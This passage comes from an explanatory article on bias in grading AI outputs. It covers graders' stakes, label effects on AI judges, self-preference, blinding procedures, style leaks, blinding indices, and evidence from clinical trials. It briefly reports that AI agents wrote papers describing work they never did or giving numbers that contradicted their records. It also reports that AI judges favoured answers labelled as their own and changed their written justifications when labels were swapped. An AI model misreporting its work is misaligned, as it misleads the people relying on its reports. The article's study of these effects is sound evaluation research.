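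But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. An unbiased reviewer would have had to score the papers two or three points higher to reach the accepting half of the scale. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have ruled them out before anyone read them. An AI reviewer that the agents used to check their drafts never recommended acceptance, although one outside AI tool did so for early drafts. The human reviewers also judged some things favorably. They praised the literature reviews, thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, and gave one paper three out of four for originality.

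The exact scores are less certain than the rejections. The reviewers marked only AI papers for the study, so nobody can tell how strictly they would have marked a competing paper by humans. The explanation for the failure is less certain still. Kirgis and colleagues attribute it largely to poor judgement and a lack of creativity, but some co-authors preferred other explanations, such as faulty reasoning. A researcher's prior views influence the answer to a question like that much more than they influence a judgement of whether a paper is too long.

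Choosing judges with no stake in the result would mean losing expertise, because the people who know a research question best have usually tried to answer it. Reviewers without that knowledge are unreliable in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two NeurIPS conference committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

One compromise is for the experts to set their conditions before they see any answers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions that a paper on it had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all its conditions. A scientist could still set the conditions too high, but couldn't add one after reading a paper they disliked. An integrity check also failed 114 of the papers, mostly because they described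 work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Someone with no opinion about the science could check for most of these problems.

### Developers marking their own models

AI companies have larger sums at stake than any of these researchers. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted its attempts. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct but accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong.

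That mistake favoured the company, but it isn't good evidence that the company's interest caused it, because a false step in a long proof can fool a neutral reader too. Finding out would require checking whether OpenAI's errors also go against it, and one error is too few for that. The correction was possible because OpenAI had published the proofs, not just a score, so outside mathematicians could check them.

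For the second set of problems, the organisers had an anonymous jury of specialists grade the answers rather than leaving it to the companies, and the best model solved six of ten, according to Castelvecchi (2026) in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the stricter rules. An independent jury can't grade models whose developers stay away, so a developer's stake in the result can still affect which models appear.

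### How to isolate the effect of a stake

Two graders with opposite stakes can reveal more than either could alone, as long as they mark the same answers. Suppose one has bet on Model A and the other on Model B, and each marks every answer from both models:

| Grader | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs A | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Backs B | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

B's backer is seven points stricter on average, which is ordinary severity and doesn't affect who wins. The stake could explain at most the six-point difference between the two leads. Even that difference might have another cause, since B's backer may dislike A's writing and may have bet on B for that reason.

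A researcher could separate the two by recruiting many graders and randomly choosing which model each one gets a bonus for. Taste and severity would then be about equal in both groups, so any remaining difference between the leads would come from the bonus. Caplan and Barnett could have done a small part of this by swapping their two sets of GPT-4 answers and marking them again. Caplan could also have mixed the AI's paper in with his students' and marked them all without names. But a cash bonus is a poor substitute for years of public argument, so even a well-run experiment might underestimate how much a committed critic or a proud developer shifts a borderline mark.

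## AI judges that are told whose answer they are marking

An AI judge that marks every answer in a test by itself is also a single grader, and it is much easier to experiment on than a person. Label experiments on people usually have to compare separate groups, because people remember essays they have already marked. An AI judge starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can have it mark the same text a hundred times under each of two names. Any difference in the average marks beyond chance comes from the name.

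### Three chatbots under each other's names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no model names attached, with the right names, and with two sets of wrong names. They voted for the best post under each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The table shows how often each judge voted for its own post.

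| Judge | No name | Its own name | A rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as Claude) |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as Gemini) |

A post received a larger share of the votes when it was labelled Claude and a smaller share when it was labelled Gemini, whoever had written it. Gemini itself voted against posts labelled Gemini, so simple self-favouritism can't explain the pattern.

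The fall in Claude's share from 60% to 18.5% overstates the effect of the name Gemini. The researchers changed all three names at once, so when Claude's post was labelled "Gemini", ChatGPT's post was labelled "Claude" and gained votes from its new name. The ratings moved much less, by at most 1.2 points out of ten. The votes could move further because a small preference can decide a close contest, as it did with human readers. If a judge's ratings of two equally good posts vary between readings with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, each post wins half the votes, but a label that adds 0.3 points to one of them gives it 76%. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only ten titles.

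### Statements from "a person from China"

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no source and nine times with a different stated source each time, such as "a person", an unnamed language model, or a person from a particular country, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

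When the judges were given no source for the statements, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to a language model had an effect that would rarely matter in practice. It lowered the average by less than one percentage point for three judges and raised it by 0.6 points for the fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini.

Attributing the statements to a person from China had a larger effect, and all four judges agreed with them less. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, changed most. Its average agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 on international politics, where o3-mini's fell by only 2.6. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese source.

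DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", because it expected someone from China to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suspect that the models were rating whether a statement fitted its supposed source. Although these ratings didn't measure quality, a judge that expects a weak model to be wrong could mismark that model's answers in the same way.

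### "Your own" and "another language model"

A label such as "Claude" carries a reputation, and when the judge is Claude, it also marks the work as the judge's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) separated the two by not naming any model. They told ten judges either that a piece of work was "your own selection" or that it was by "another language model".

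Chae and colleagues also removed writing style from the experiment. Each model picked 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200, and the judges rated these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs made up of one of its own selections and one from another model, which it had rated about equally without labels. The judge then rated both selections in each pair under both labels.

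Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on average, and who had really chosen them made no detectable difference. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled work, six judges gave higher ratings to work labelled "your own" and lower ratings to work with the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for the other label. The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the feasibility mark by 0.1.

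A judge also has to know which model it is before it can favour its own name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of chatbots. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o nearly always gave its own name the pleasant words. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, it had no preference, apparently because nothing there identified it as ChatGPT. Adding one sentence that identified it as ChatGPT restored the preference, and identifying it as Gemini or Claude instead made it prefer that name. Matching words is a very different task from marking answers, but the result may explain why judges don't always favour their own names.

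### Names on factual answers and in filenames

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, August 2026) also compared anonymous with named scoring. Seven AI judges scored three models' answers to 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. No judge scored its own answers, which left 18 pairings of judge and writer. Pardasani and Singh conclude that naming the writer hardly affected scores on factual questions and affected them more on politically sensitive ones.

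That may well be right, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports 18 significance tests on each half of the questions, and about one in each half would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if names had no effect. One passed on the factual half and two on the other. The largest significant difference, seven points for one judge on questions about the trade conflict over computer chips, comes from a smaller subset, and the paper doesn't state the scoring scale. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the text describes a positive gap as a rise in the score once the judge knows the name, but the formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap would mean a fall.

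Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used newer models and repeated the marking far more times. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon marked the writing quality of four documents that Popov had written himself. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and each judge marked each version 152 times. When the filename included an AI model's name, GPT and Gemini gave lower marks on average and Claude gave higher ones, by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten. Two of the judges marked documents with their own name down slightly, and the third showed at most a slight preference for its own.

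Names changed the marks of some documents by much more than these averages, so a judge can look unbiased on average and still mark particular answers differently because of a name. Claude Sonnet gave an exam answer 0.75 points more under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less. When Popov repeated the experiment with 90 AI-written texts, less than a fifth of the label's influence on Sonnet was a steady bias, and the rest varied with the text. For the other two judges, the steady part was a little over 60%.

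### Why the results conflict

The table gives each effect on ratings as a share of the scale, which leaves out the votes in the blog-post experiment.

| Study | Label | Average change in ratings | Same direction for every judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | Model names | Up to 12% | Yes |
| Germani and Spitale | Unnamed language model | Under 1% | No |
| Germani and Spitale | Person from China | Up to 6% | Yes |
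| Chae and colleagues | "Your own" or another's | 7% (stories), 2% (proposals) | Yes (stories) |
| Pardasani and Singh | Model names | Scale not stated | No |
| Popov | AI names in filenames | 1–2% | No |

Newer models may be less sensitive to names, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that. The question the judge has to answer probably matters more. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that eight AI judges all trusted answers to health questions more when the answers were labelled as written by a human. Nahar and colleagues also tested three AI judges in the logical fallacy experiment described earlier, but the label hardly changed the judges' ratings. Both experiments included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Sun and colleagues asked about trust, which can reasonably depend on who wrote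 the health advice, whereas an author's identity has no bearing on whether an argument is logical.

However, a clear rule doesn't always protect a judge from being swayed by labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 13 AI models choose which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with the labels reversed. One of the styles banned the letter "e", which GPT-4's version used nine times. The judges still chose that version in 23 of 36 runs when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 under the true label. Models of that period were bad at counting letters, so this rule was less clear-cut for them than it looks.

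The judges' written explanations also changed with the labels. In a larger follow-up, Haverals and Martin compared what a judge wrote about the same two passages under true and reversed labels. In 30% of the cases where the judge discussed rule-following both times, it argued for a different passage when the labels were reversed. Someone who read only one of the explanations would probably have found it convincing.

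### A preference that needs no label

All of these effects depend on what the judge reads about the source. A judge may also favour its own writing when nobody has told it who wrote what. Popov measured both effects on the 90 AI-written texts, in points out of ten:

| Judge | Bonus for its own writing, unlabelled | Further bonus for its own name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
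| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The first column shows the bonus each judge gives its own writing, adjusted for how strict the judge is and how well each model writes. The second compares the scores a judge gives its own texts under its own name and under its rivals' names. Hiding the names would remove the second bonus but leave the first, which is much larger for GPT and Gemini. Claude marked its own writing down, so one can't assume every judge favours itself.

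Judges can recognise their own work by its style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer over another model's in 73% of pairs, although its answer was right in only 66% of them. Replacing two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge worse at recognising the answer as its own and less likely to choose it when it was wrong.

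The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style by having the judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own words, but its preference for its own wrong answers grew. Once the styles were alike, the judge seems to have picked whichever answer matched its own conclusion. Rewording cannot fix this, because a model that gets a question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer from any source.

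Some apparent self-preference is accurate judgement of quality. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own story selections 1.09 points above other models', but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference after adjusting for strictness and quality and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. This doesn't contradict Popov's results, because the selections contained no prose for a judge to recognise.

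### What carries over to human graders

These experiments show that a name alone can change a grader's marks when the text, the instructions and the grader stay the same, but they can't show how much it changes a person's marks. Haverals and Martin gave the same choice of passages to 556 people, and reversing the labels moved their choices by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 for the AI models. On logical fallacies, however, the label swayed people but barely affected AI judges. The direction of the effect can also differ. People were less likely to choose the passage that broke the ban on "e" when it carried a human label, although only about 30 people saw it under each label.

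Running an AI judge 152 times gives a precise estimate of that judge's bias, but the judge is still only one grader. Popov's three judges differed in whether an AI name raised or lowered their marks, and three people might differ just as much. A name's effect on a person's marks may also vary from one answer to the next, as it did with Claude Sonnet. That would be very hard to detect, because a person can't mark the same answer afresh 152 times.

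Human graders can show a bias similar to self-preference without being told or recognizing which model wrote an answer. A grader who shares a model's misconception will pass its wrong answer, and will pass the same mistake from any other model. If one model makes that mistake more often than the others, it gains an advantage that a correct answer key can remove but hiding the models' names cannot.

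## Hiding the source: how blinding works and how it fails

Hiding the models' names can stop a model's reputation, or the grader's own stake, from deciding how doubtful answers are graded, as long as the grader can't tell which model wrote each answer. The names should be hidden before grading begins. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of the practice in medicine, no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias afterwards.

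### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models on 100 questions that need written answers. A blinded marking would go like this:

1. Write the rubric and the tolerance rule, and try them on a few practice answers that won't count.
2. Save the original outputs, then make copies without model names, dates, file properties or anything else that identifies the source.
3. Mix in some answers written by people, and second copies of perhaps 20 answers to check the grader's consistency.
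4. Give every answer its own random code, and keep the list that links codes to sources where the grader won't see it.
5. Shuffle the answers and mark them all.
6. Lock the marks.
7. Ask the grader to guess the sources, then open the code list and work out the scores.

The grader writes the rubric before reading the answers, because someone who has already read them may write a rule that suits one of them. For example, if a question about scurvy asks for a nutrient, a grader who has just read and liked the answer "not eating enough fresh fruit" will easily find reasons to accept it, even though it gives a cause instead.

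Each answer needs its own code. If the marking sheet labels all 100 of a model's answers "System A", a grader who recognises one of them knows the source of the rest.

Shuffling all the answers together spreads the grader's drift and fatigue across the models, but the grader has to switch to a new question every time. Marking all the answers to one question together, in random order, makes it easier to apply the tolerance rule evenly. However, seeing the models' answers side by side makes their styles easier to tell apart and risks the contrast effects that teachers showed when marking essays. Grouping by question is probably better for short answers with a key, and complete shuffling for long ones.

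Including human answers among the AI outputs makes it harder for a grader to assume that every text came from an AI. It also helps reveal whether the grader is too strict, since one who fails answers that experts have already approved is probably too strict with the models as well. The human answers work only if they look like the rest, so someone has to type them up in the same layout.

A grader can lock the marks simply by emailing the finished sheet to a colleague before opening the code list. If the grader later finds a mistake, they can still report it, but readers will see both the original mark and the correction.

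### Working alone

An evaluator working alone can use a script to do most of the blinding. The script reads the saved outputs, deletes identifying details, assigns codes, shuffles the answers, and writes the marking sheet and the code list to separate files. Any current chatbot can write such a script in a minute or two.

Blinding is usually weakest at the step before, when the answers are collected. An evaluator who types the questions into each chatbot will read at least some of the answers with the model's name at the top of the screen. It is better to have the script send the questions through the models' programming interfaces and save the replies unread.

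The evaluator could still open the code list early, so a script guards against self-deception but not cheating. A helper with no expertise can prevent this by keeping the code list until the evaluator hands in the marks.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built similar safeguards into the software for *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, a study of how AI models interpret other minds. AI judges scored nine models' descriptions of silent cartoons in which triangles chase or tease each other. The judges saw a code in place of each model's name, and the software saved every run in a file that later runs couldn't overwrite. Zhang and colleagues avoid the term "double-blind" because they deliberately told the judges what each cartoon was meant to show. Instead, they list exactly what they hid and from whom.

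Explaining how assessors were blinded is more informative than just saying they were "blinded". *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 studies that relied on an assessor's ratings. All 18 reported blinding their assessors, but five didn't explain how.

### What else to hide

Hired graders don't need to know which model the evaluator expects to win, or even that the test compares models. An evaluator who grades alone can't forget their own hypothesis, so hiding the source matters more for them. Graders shouldn't see one another's marks until they have finished, because a grader who sees earlier marks will be tempted to follow them.

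Earlier scores can bias a grader as much as names can. A grader who knows that a model got 90% on last year's version of a test may find a score of 60% suspicious and look for credit they missed. Zhang and colleagues found a problem of this kind in their own instructions to judges. They wanted to compare the models' scores with published human scores for the same cartoons, but an early version gave the judges each cartoon's average human score. An audit found that this made the comparison partly circular, and the team removed the averages.

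A blinded grader can also inherit bias from whoever prepared the material. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a committee that decides, without knowing a patient's treatment, whether the patient suffered a harmful event. If the researcher who described the event to the committee knew the treatment, they may have overstated or understated it. In an AI test, a helper who tidies the answers and knows their sources could trim one model's rambling and leave another's. A script that makes the same cuts for every model avoids this, as does a helper who doesn't know the sources.

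### An exam paper among 200 others

*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) describes one of the most thorough attempts to hide that answers came from an AI. In February 2023, Bordt and von Luxburg gave ChatGPT a second-year algorithms and data structures exam from their university in Tübingen. They asked it for short, precise answers, copied these by hand onto an ordinary exam sheet, and mixed the sheet in with the papers of about 200 students.

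Ten teaching assistants then marked the exam together in one room on one day, each taking one of the ten exercises. They didn't know that the pile contained an AI's paper, or that this was an experiment. An experimenter in the room saw no sign that anyone had noticed. Some of ChatGPT's answers were strange, such as a jumble of characters where the exam asked for graphs, but some students' answers made little more sense.

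ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40. The pass mark was 20, and the students averaged 23.9. Copying the answers by hand had removed their formatting, and the instruction to be brief had removed most of the chatter. Each assistant marked the same exercise for everyone, so a harsh or lenient marker affected ChatGPT and the students alike.

Blinding didn't make the marks accurate, though. One assistant missed a partial mistake that would have lowered ChatGPT's score by half a point, to exactly the pass mark. A slightly stricter assistant on any exercise could have put it below the pass mark.

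Bordt and von Luxburg later gave the exam to GPT-4 and marked it at 24 points by the same scheme, but the marking wasn't blind. The 3.5-point improvement therefore reflects both a better model and a different marking procedure. An extra third of a point on each exercise would account for nearly all of it. Much of the gain is probably still real, because GPT-4 solved some multiple-choice questions that the older version got wrong, and a grader has little room to be generous on those.

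### Raters who had already seen the answers

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, hid the sources from 47 people who had collected the answers themselves. Each participant put 62 questions to ten AI models through the models' own websites and collected 620 answers. After identifying data was removed, the participants compared each answer with an expert's reference answer and rated it from 1 to 5 in a spreadsheet that hid the model's name.

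A participant might well remember that one chatbot had given an unusually good answer about a contract, or had refused a question about safety, even though nobody could remember 620 answers word for word. Participants had also just had 62 conversations with each model, which is good practice in recognising its style. They were already heavy users, and most used chatbots at least 40 times a week. The paper doesn't describe any test of whether they could tell the models apart.

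Claude and Gemini scored more than a full point higher than the other eight models on the five-point scale. Recognition alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though it could more easily explain a smaller one. Gemini also did about as badly as the bottom models on questions of professional knowledge, whereas participants who simply liked its name should have given it high marks everywhere.

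Each participant could have passed their 620 answers to the next person on the list and rated a stranger's set instead. This would have taken almost no extra work and would have removed the memories of particular answers, though not the familiarity with each model's style.

### The GPT-5 and GPT-4o votes

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder. An anonymous developer built a website where users could test whether they really preferred the old one. VentureBeat reported that visitors saw pairs of unlabelled replies to the same prompt, chose the better one in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and then learned which model they had favoured.

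The developer instructed both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". The developer also used a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason before replying. These choices strengthened the blinding but narrowed the comparison, because people had complained about GPT-5's manner and the instruction suppressed much of both models' manner.

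Among the people who posted their results, a slight majority favoured GPT-5. This is weak evidence, since people whose result surprised them were probably more likely to post it. Each individual result was also weak evidence of a preference, because half of all visitors with no preference would finish 20 rounds with a split of 12 to 8 or wider by chance.

Surge AI ran a blinded comparison at about the same time, without removing stylistic differences between the models. In 850 conversations, 490 paid evaluators discussed personal matters with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". Surge reassigned the labels at random each time. GPT-4o won 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% tied. Surge describes this as both a slight preference and a clear one. If the evaluators had no overall preference, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in eight.

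The two results are compatible, even though they point in opposite directions. GPT-4o used emojis and warm phrases, while GPT-5 tended to end with a stock phrase beginning "If you like, I can". A regular user could have recognised either model from these habits, but Surge wanted people to judge those same qualities, so removing them would have defeated the purpose.

Public voting arenas face the same trade-off on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompt and see the two models' names only after voting. This protects the ranking from visitors who would otherwise vote for a famous name. It offers less protection from anyone who wants a particular model to win, because they can ask each model who made it or learn to recognise its style. Organisers can discard conversations in which a model names itself, but they can't detect when a voter recognises a model by its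 style.

### How answers give their authors away

Professional graders face these clues too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 work tasks, such as making spreadsheets, slides and legal documents, from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work to compare each model's work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

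The team removed the models' names from filenames but did not change the outputs' style or content. It acknowledges that the experts may still have worked out the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval compares AI work with human work, so blinding could fail even if an expert couldn't identify the model. A misplaced em dash could suggest that an AI had written the document, and any preference the expert had for human work could then affect their judgment.

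| Leak | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-naming | Grok called itself Grok | Replace every model name with the same neutral word |
| Stock phrases | GPT-5's closing offers of help | Cut openings and closings by a fixed rule |
| Formatting | GPT-4o's emojis | Convert every answer to plain text |
| Length | GPT-4o's more expansive replies | Set a word limit in the prompt |
| Refusals | Claude and Gemini made 55 of the 82 refusals in the study by Aledhari and colleagues | Score refusals by rule, without a grader |
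| Familiarity | Graders who use the models every day | Choose graders who rarely use them |

The last remedy is the hardest to apply because the people best qualified to grade AI outputs often use AI heavily, and most experts in any field now have a favourite chatbot.

Rewriting every answer in one neutral style would hide more clues to its source, but the rewriter may also fix mistakes or add new ones. It is usually safer to clean the answers moderately and then test how well this hid the source.

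### Asking graders to guess

Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking graders which model they think wrote each answer, with "don't know" as an option. Graders should guess after locking their marks, because a grader who has to name a source for every answer while marking will start looking for clues.

Suppose a test has two models, and a grader sees 100 answers from one of them. The grader identifies 70 correctly, gets 20 wrong and says "don't know" to 10. Bang's blinding index, a measure devised for drug trials, is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total:

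(70 − 20)/100 = 0.5

Random guessing would produce an index of 0, and an index of 1 means that the grader identified the source of every answer. The same counts would arise if the grader recognised 50 answers, guessed at another 40 and got half of those right, so an index of 0.5 suggests that the grader recognised about half the answers. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.16.

The index needs to be calculated separately for each model. A grader who answers "GPT" every time, without recognising anything, scores 1 on GPT's answers and −1 on the rival's, which average to 0.

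With more than two models, random guesses are mostly wrong, so the formula has to change. Dividing the wrong guesses by the number of other models restores the zero point. For k models, the index becomes

(right − wrong/(k − 1))/total

With ten models, the same 70 right and 20 wrong guesses give 0.68, which is higher than 0.5 because getting 70 right by luck is much harder with ten names to choose from.

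A high index doesn't prove that the marks are biased. The grader may have recognised the better model because its answers were better, just as a patient may guess that they received the real drug because they recovered. Asking graders to explain each guess helps to separate these cases. "It used an em dash" points to a leak, while "it was the only one that got the dose right" may only show that the grader could tell a good answer from a bad one. A low index is easier to interpret, because if graders can't identify the models even when they try, the names can hardly have affected their marks.

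### When style is part of the work

Plain text would have hidden the models better in GDPval, but it would also have hidden faults that a client would notice. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The team prompted the model to check its work and layout, which eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Part of that gain may have come from fewer errors of substance.

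Presentation also affected how the models compared. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It excelled at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, so the order might well have been different if the experts had read plain text. OpenAI ran the benchmark and a competitor's model came first, so the company's stake is unlikely to explain the result.

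*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses GDPval's tasks with an AI judge, tries to hide the source of the work while preserving its appearance. A program extracts the content, removes identifying details and adds images of the pages. The judge then compares the AI's work with the expert's, and each appears first equally often. This process deals with names and file properties, but the judge could still recognize a distinctive layout in the images.

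Whether style should count depends on what the test is for. If a question asks which deficiency causes scurvy, bullet points don't affect whether the answer is right, so an evaluator can strip them out. But the appearance of a slide deck is part of its quality. Where both content and presentation matter, the grader could first mark the content in plain text and lock those marks, then see the original documents and mark the presentation. The originals would reveal more about the source, but they couldn't affect the content marks.

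### What blinding changes in medicine

Few researchers have had the same people mark AI answers with and without blinding, but medicine has a close equivalent. In a clinical trial, an assessor may have to judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's angina has improved. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which two assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome in largely the same patients, but only one knew which treatment each patient had received.

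They divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by the one from the blinded assessments. A result below 1 means that the treatment looked better to assessors who knew which patients had received it. The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose half the untreated patients fail to recover, and blinded assessors find that treatment lowers this to 40%. With a ratio of 0.64, unblinded assessors would report about 30%, which doubles the apparent benefit from 10 percentage points to 20.

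The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among control patients, and 35% fewer among patients who received the new treatment. Their leniency towards both groups is a difference in severity, but their extra leniency towards the new treatment group is differential error.

Reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed the bias. In a test of 170 answers, that would be about five answers. The bias was large enough to matter even though the two kinds of assessor agreed fairly well, on a median of 78% of patients.

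*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) found much the same for ratings on a scale. In 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68% on average, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%.

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no such pattern. It compared different trials with and without blinding of patients, healthcare providers or assessors, and found no evidence of an average difference in the estimated effect for any of the three groups.

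Other reviews show the same split. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 earlier studies, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* covers some of the same research. The table gives their ratios for unblinded assessors. A ratio below 1 again means the treatment looked better without blinding.

| Comparison | Review | Ratio (95% interval) |
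|---|---|---|
| Two assessors in the same trial, yes-or-no outcomes | Pitre and colleagues | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Two assessors in the same trial, time until an event | *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | 0.73 (0.57–0.93) |
| Different trials, unadjusted | Pitre and colleagues | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Different trials, adjusted for other features | Pitre and colleagues (one study) | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) |
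| Different trials, objective and subjective outcomes together | *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |

Comparisons within a trial consistently show a bias, while comparisons between trials sometimes show none. One reason is that trials with blinded assessors also differ from other trials in size, quality and how patients are assigned to treatments. Those differences could create an apparent effect of blinding or hide a real one. Some trials may also have had blinded assessors without this being reported, and in others the reported blinding may have failed. Both errors make blinded and unblinded trials look more alike than they are.

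The kind of trial also matters. Most of the 21 trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, and most relied on subjective judgements, which leave more room for bias. Including outcomes such as death, which assessors rarely get wrong, would lower the average bias. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that confounding or imprecision could explain their result, but they also consider that blinding may matter less than people think. They still recommend it as a safeguard.

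The comparisons within trials are more convincing because both assessors judged the same patients. But in all 21 trials, the two assessments differed, or may have differed, in some way besides blinding, for example because one assessor examined the wound and the other a photograph of it.

The average bias found in medical trials doesn't carry over to AI tests. Assessors in a trial usually hope that the new treatment works, so their errors tend to run in the same direction. Graders of AI outputs include enthusiasts and sceptics, as well as admirers of rival companies. Their biases could cancel out across a hundred evaluations and still decide the result of each one. Blinding is also far easier for text than for surgery, where the examining doctor can see the scar. A script can hide a model's name in seconds.

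## Adding graders: agreement, disagreement and how many are needed

Blinding hides which model wrote an answer, but with a single grader, one person's reading of the rubric still decides every mark. Having a second grader mark the same answers shows which ones could have received a different mark. Researchers usually summarize the disagreements in a single statistic, but two statistics calculated from the same marks can give opposite impressions of how well the graders agree.

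### Ninety per cent agreement, twice

Percent agreement is the share of answers that both graders mark the same way. It is easy to understand but flattering, since even two people marking at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agreed no more often than chance would predict. Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates.

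Suppose two graders mark 100 answers from a strong model and 100 from a weaker one. They disagree on ten answers in each set.

| | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only grader 1 passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader 2 passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Each grader passes 90 of the strong model's answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The graders could exceed chance agreement by at most 18 percentage points, and they exceed it by eight. With the weaker model, they exceed it by 40 points out of a possible 50.

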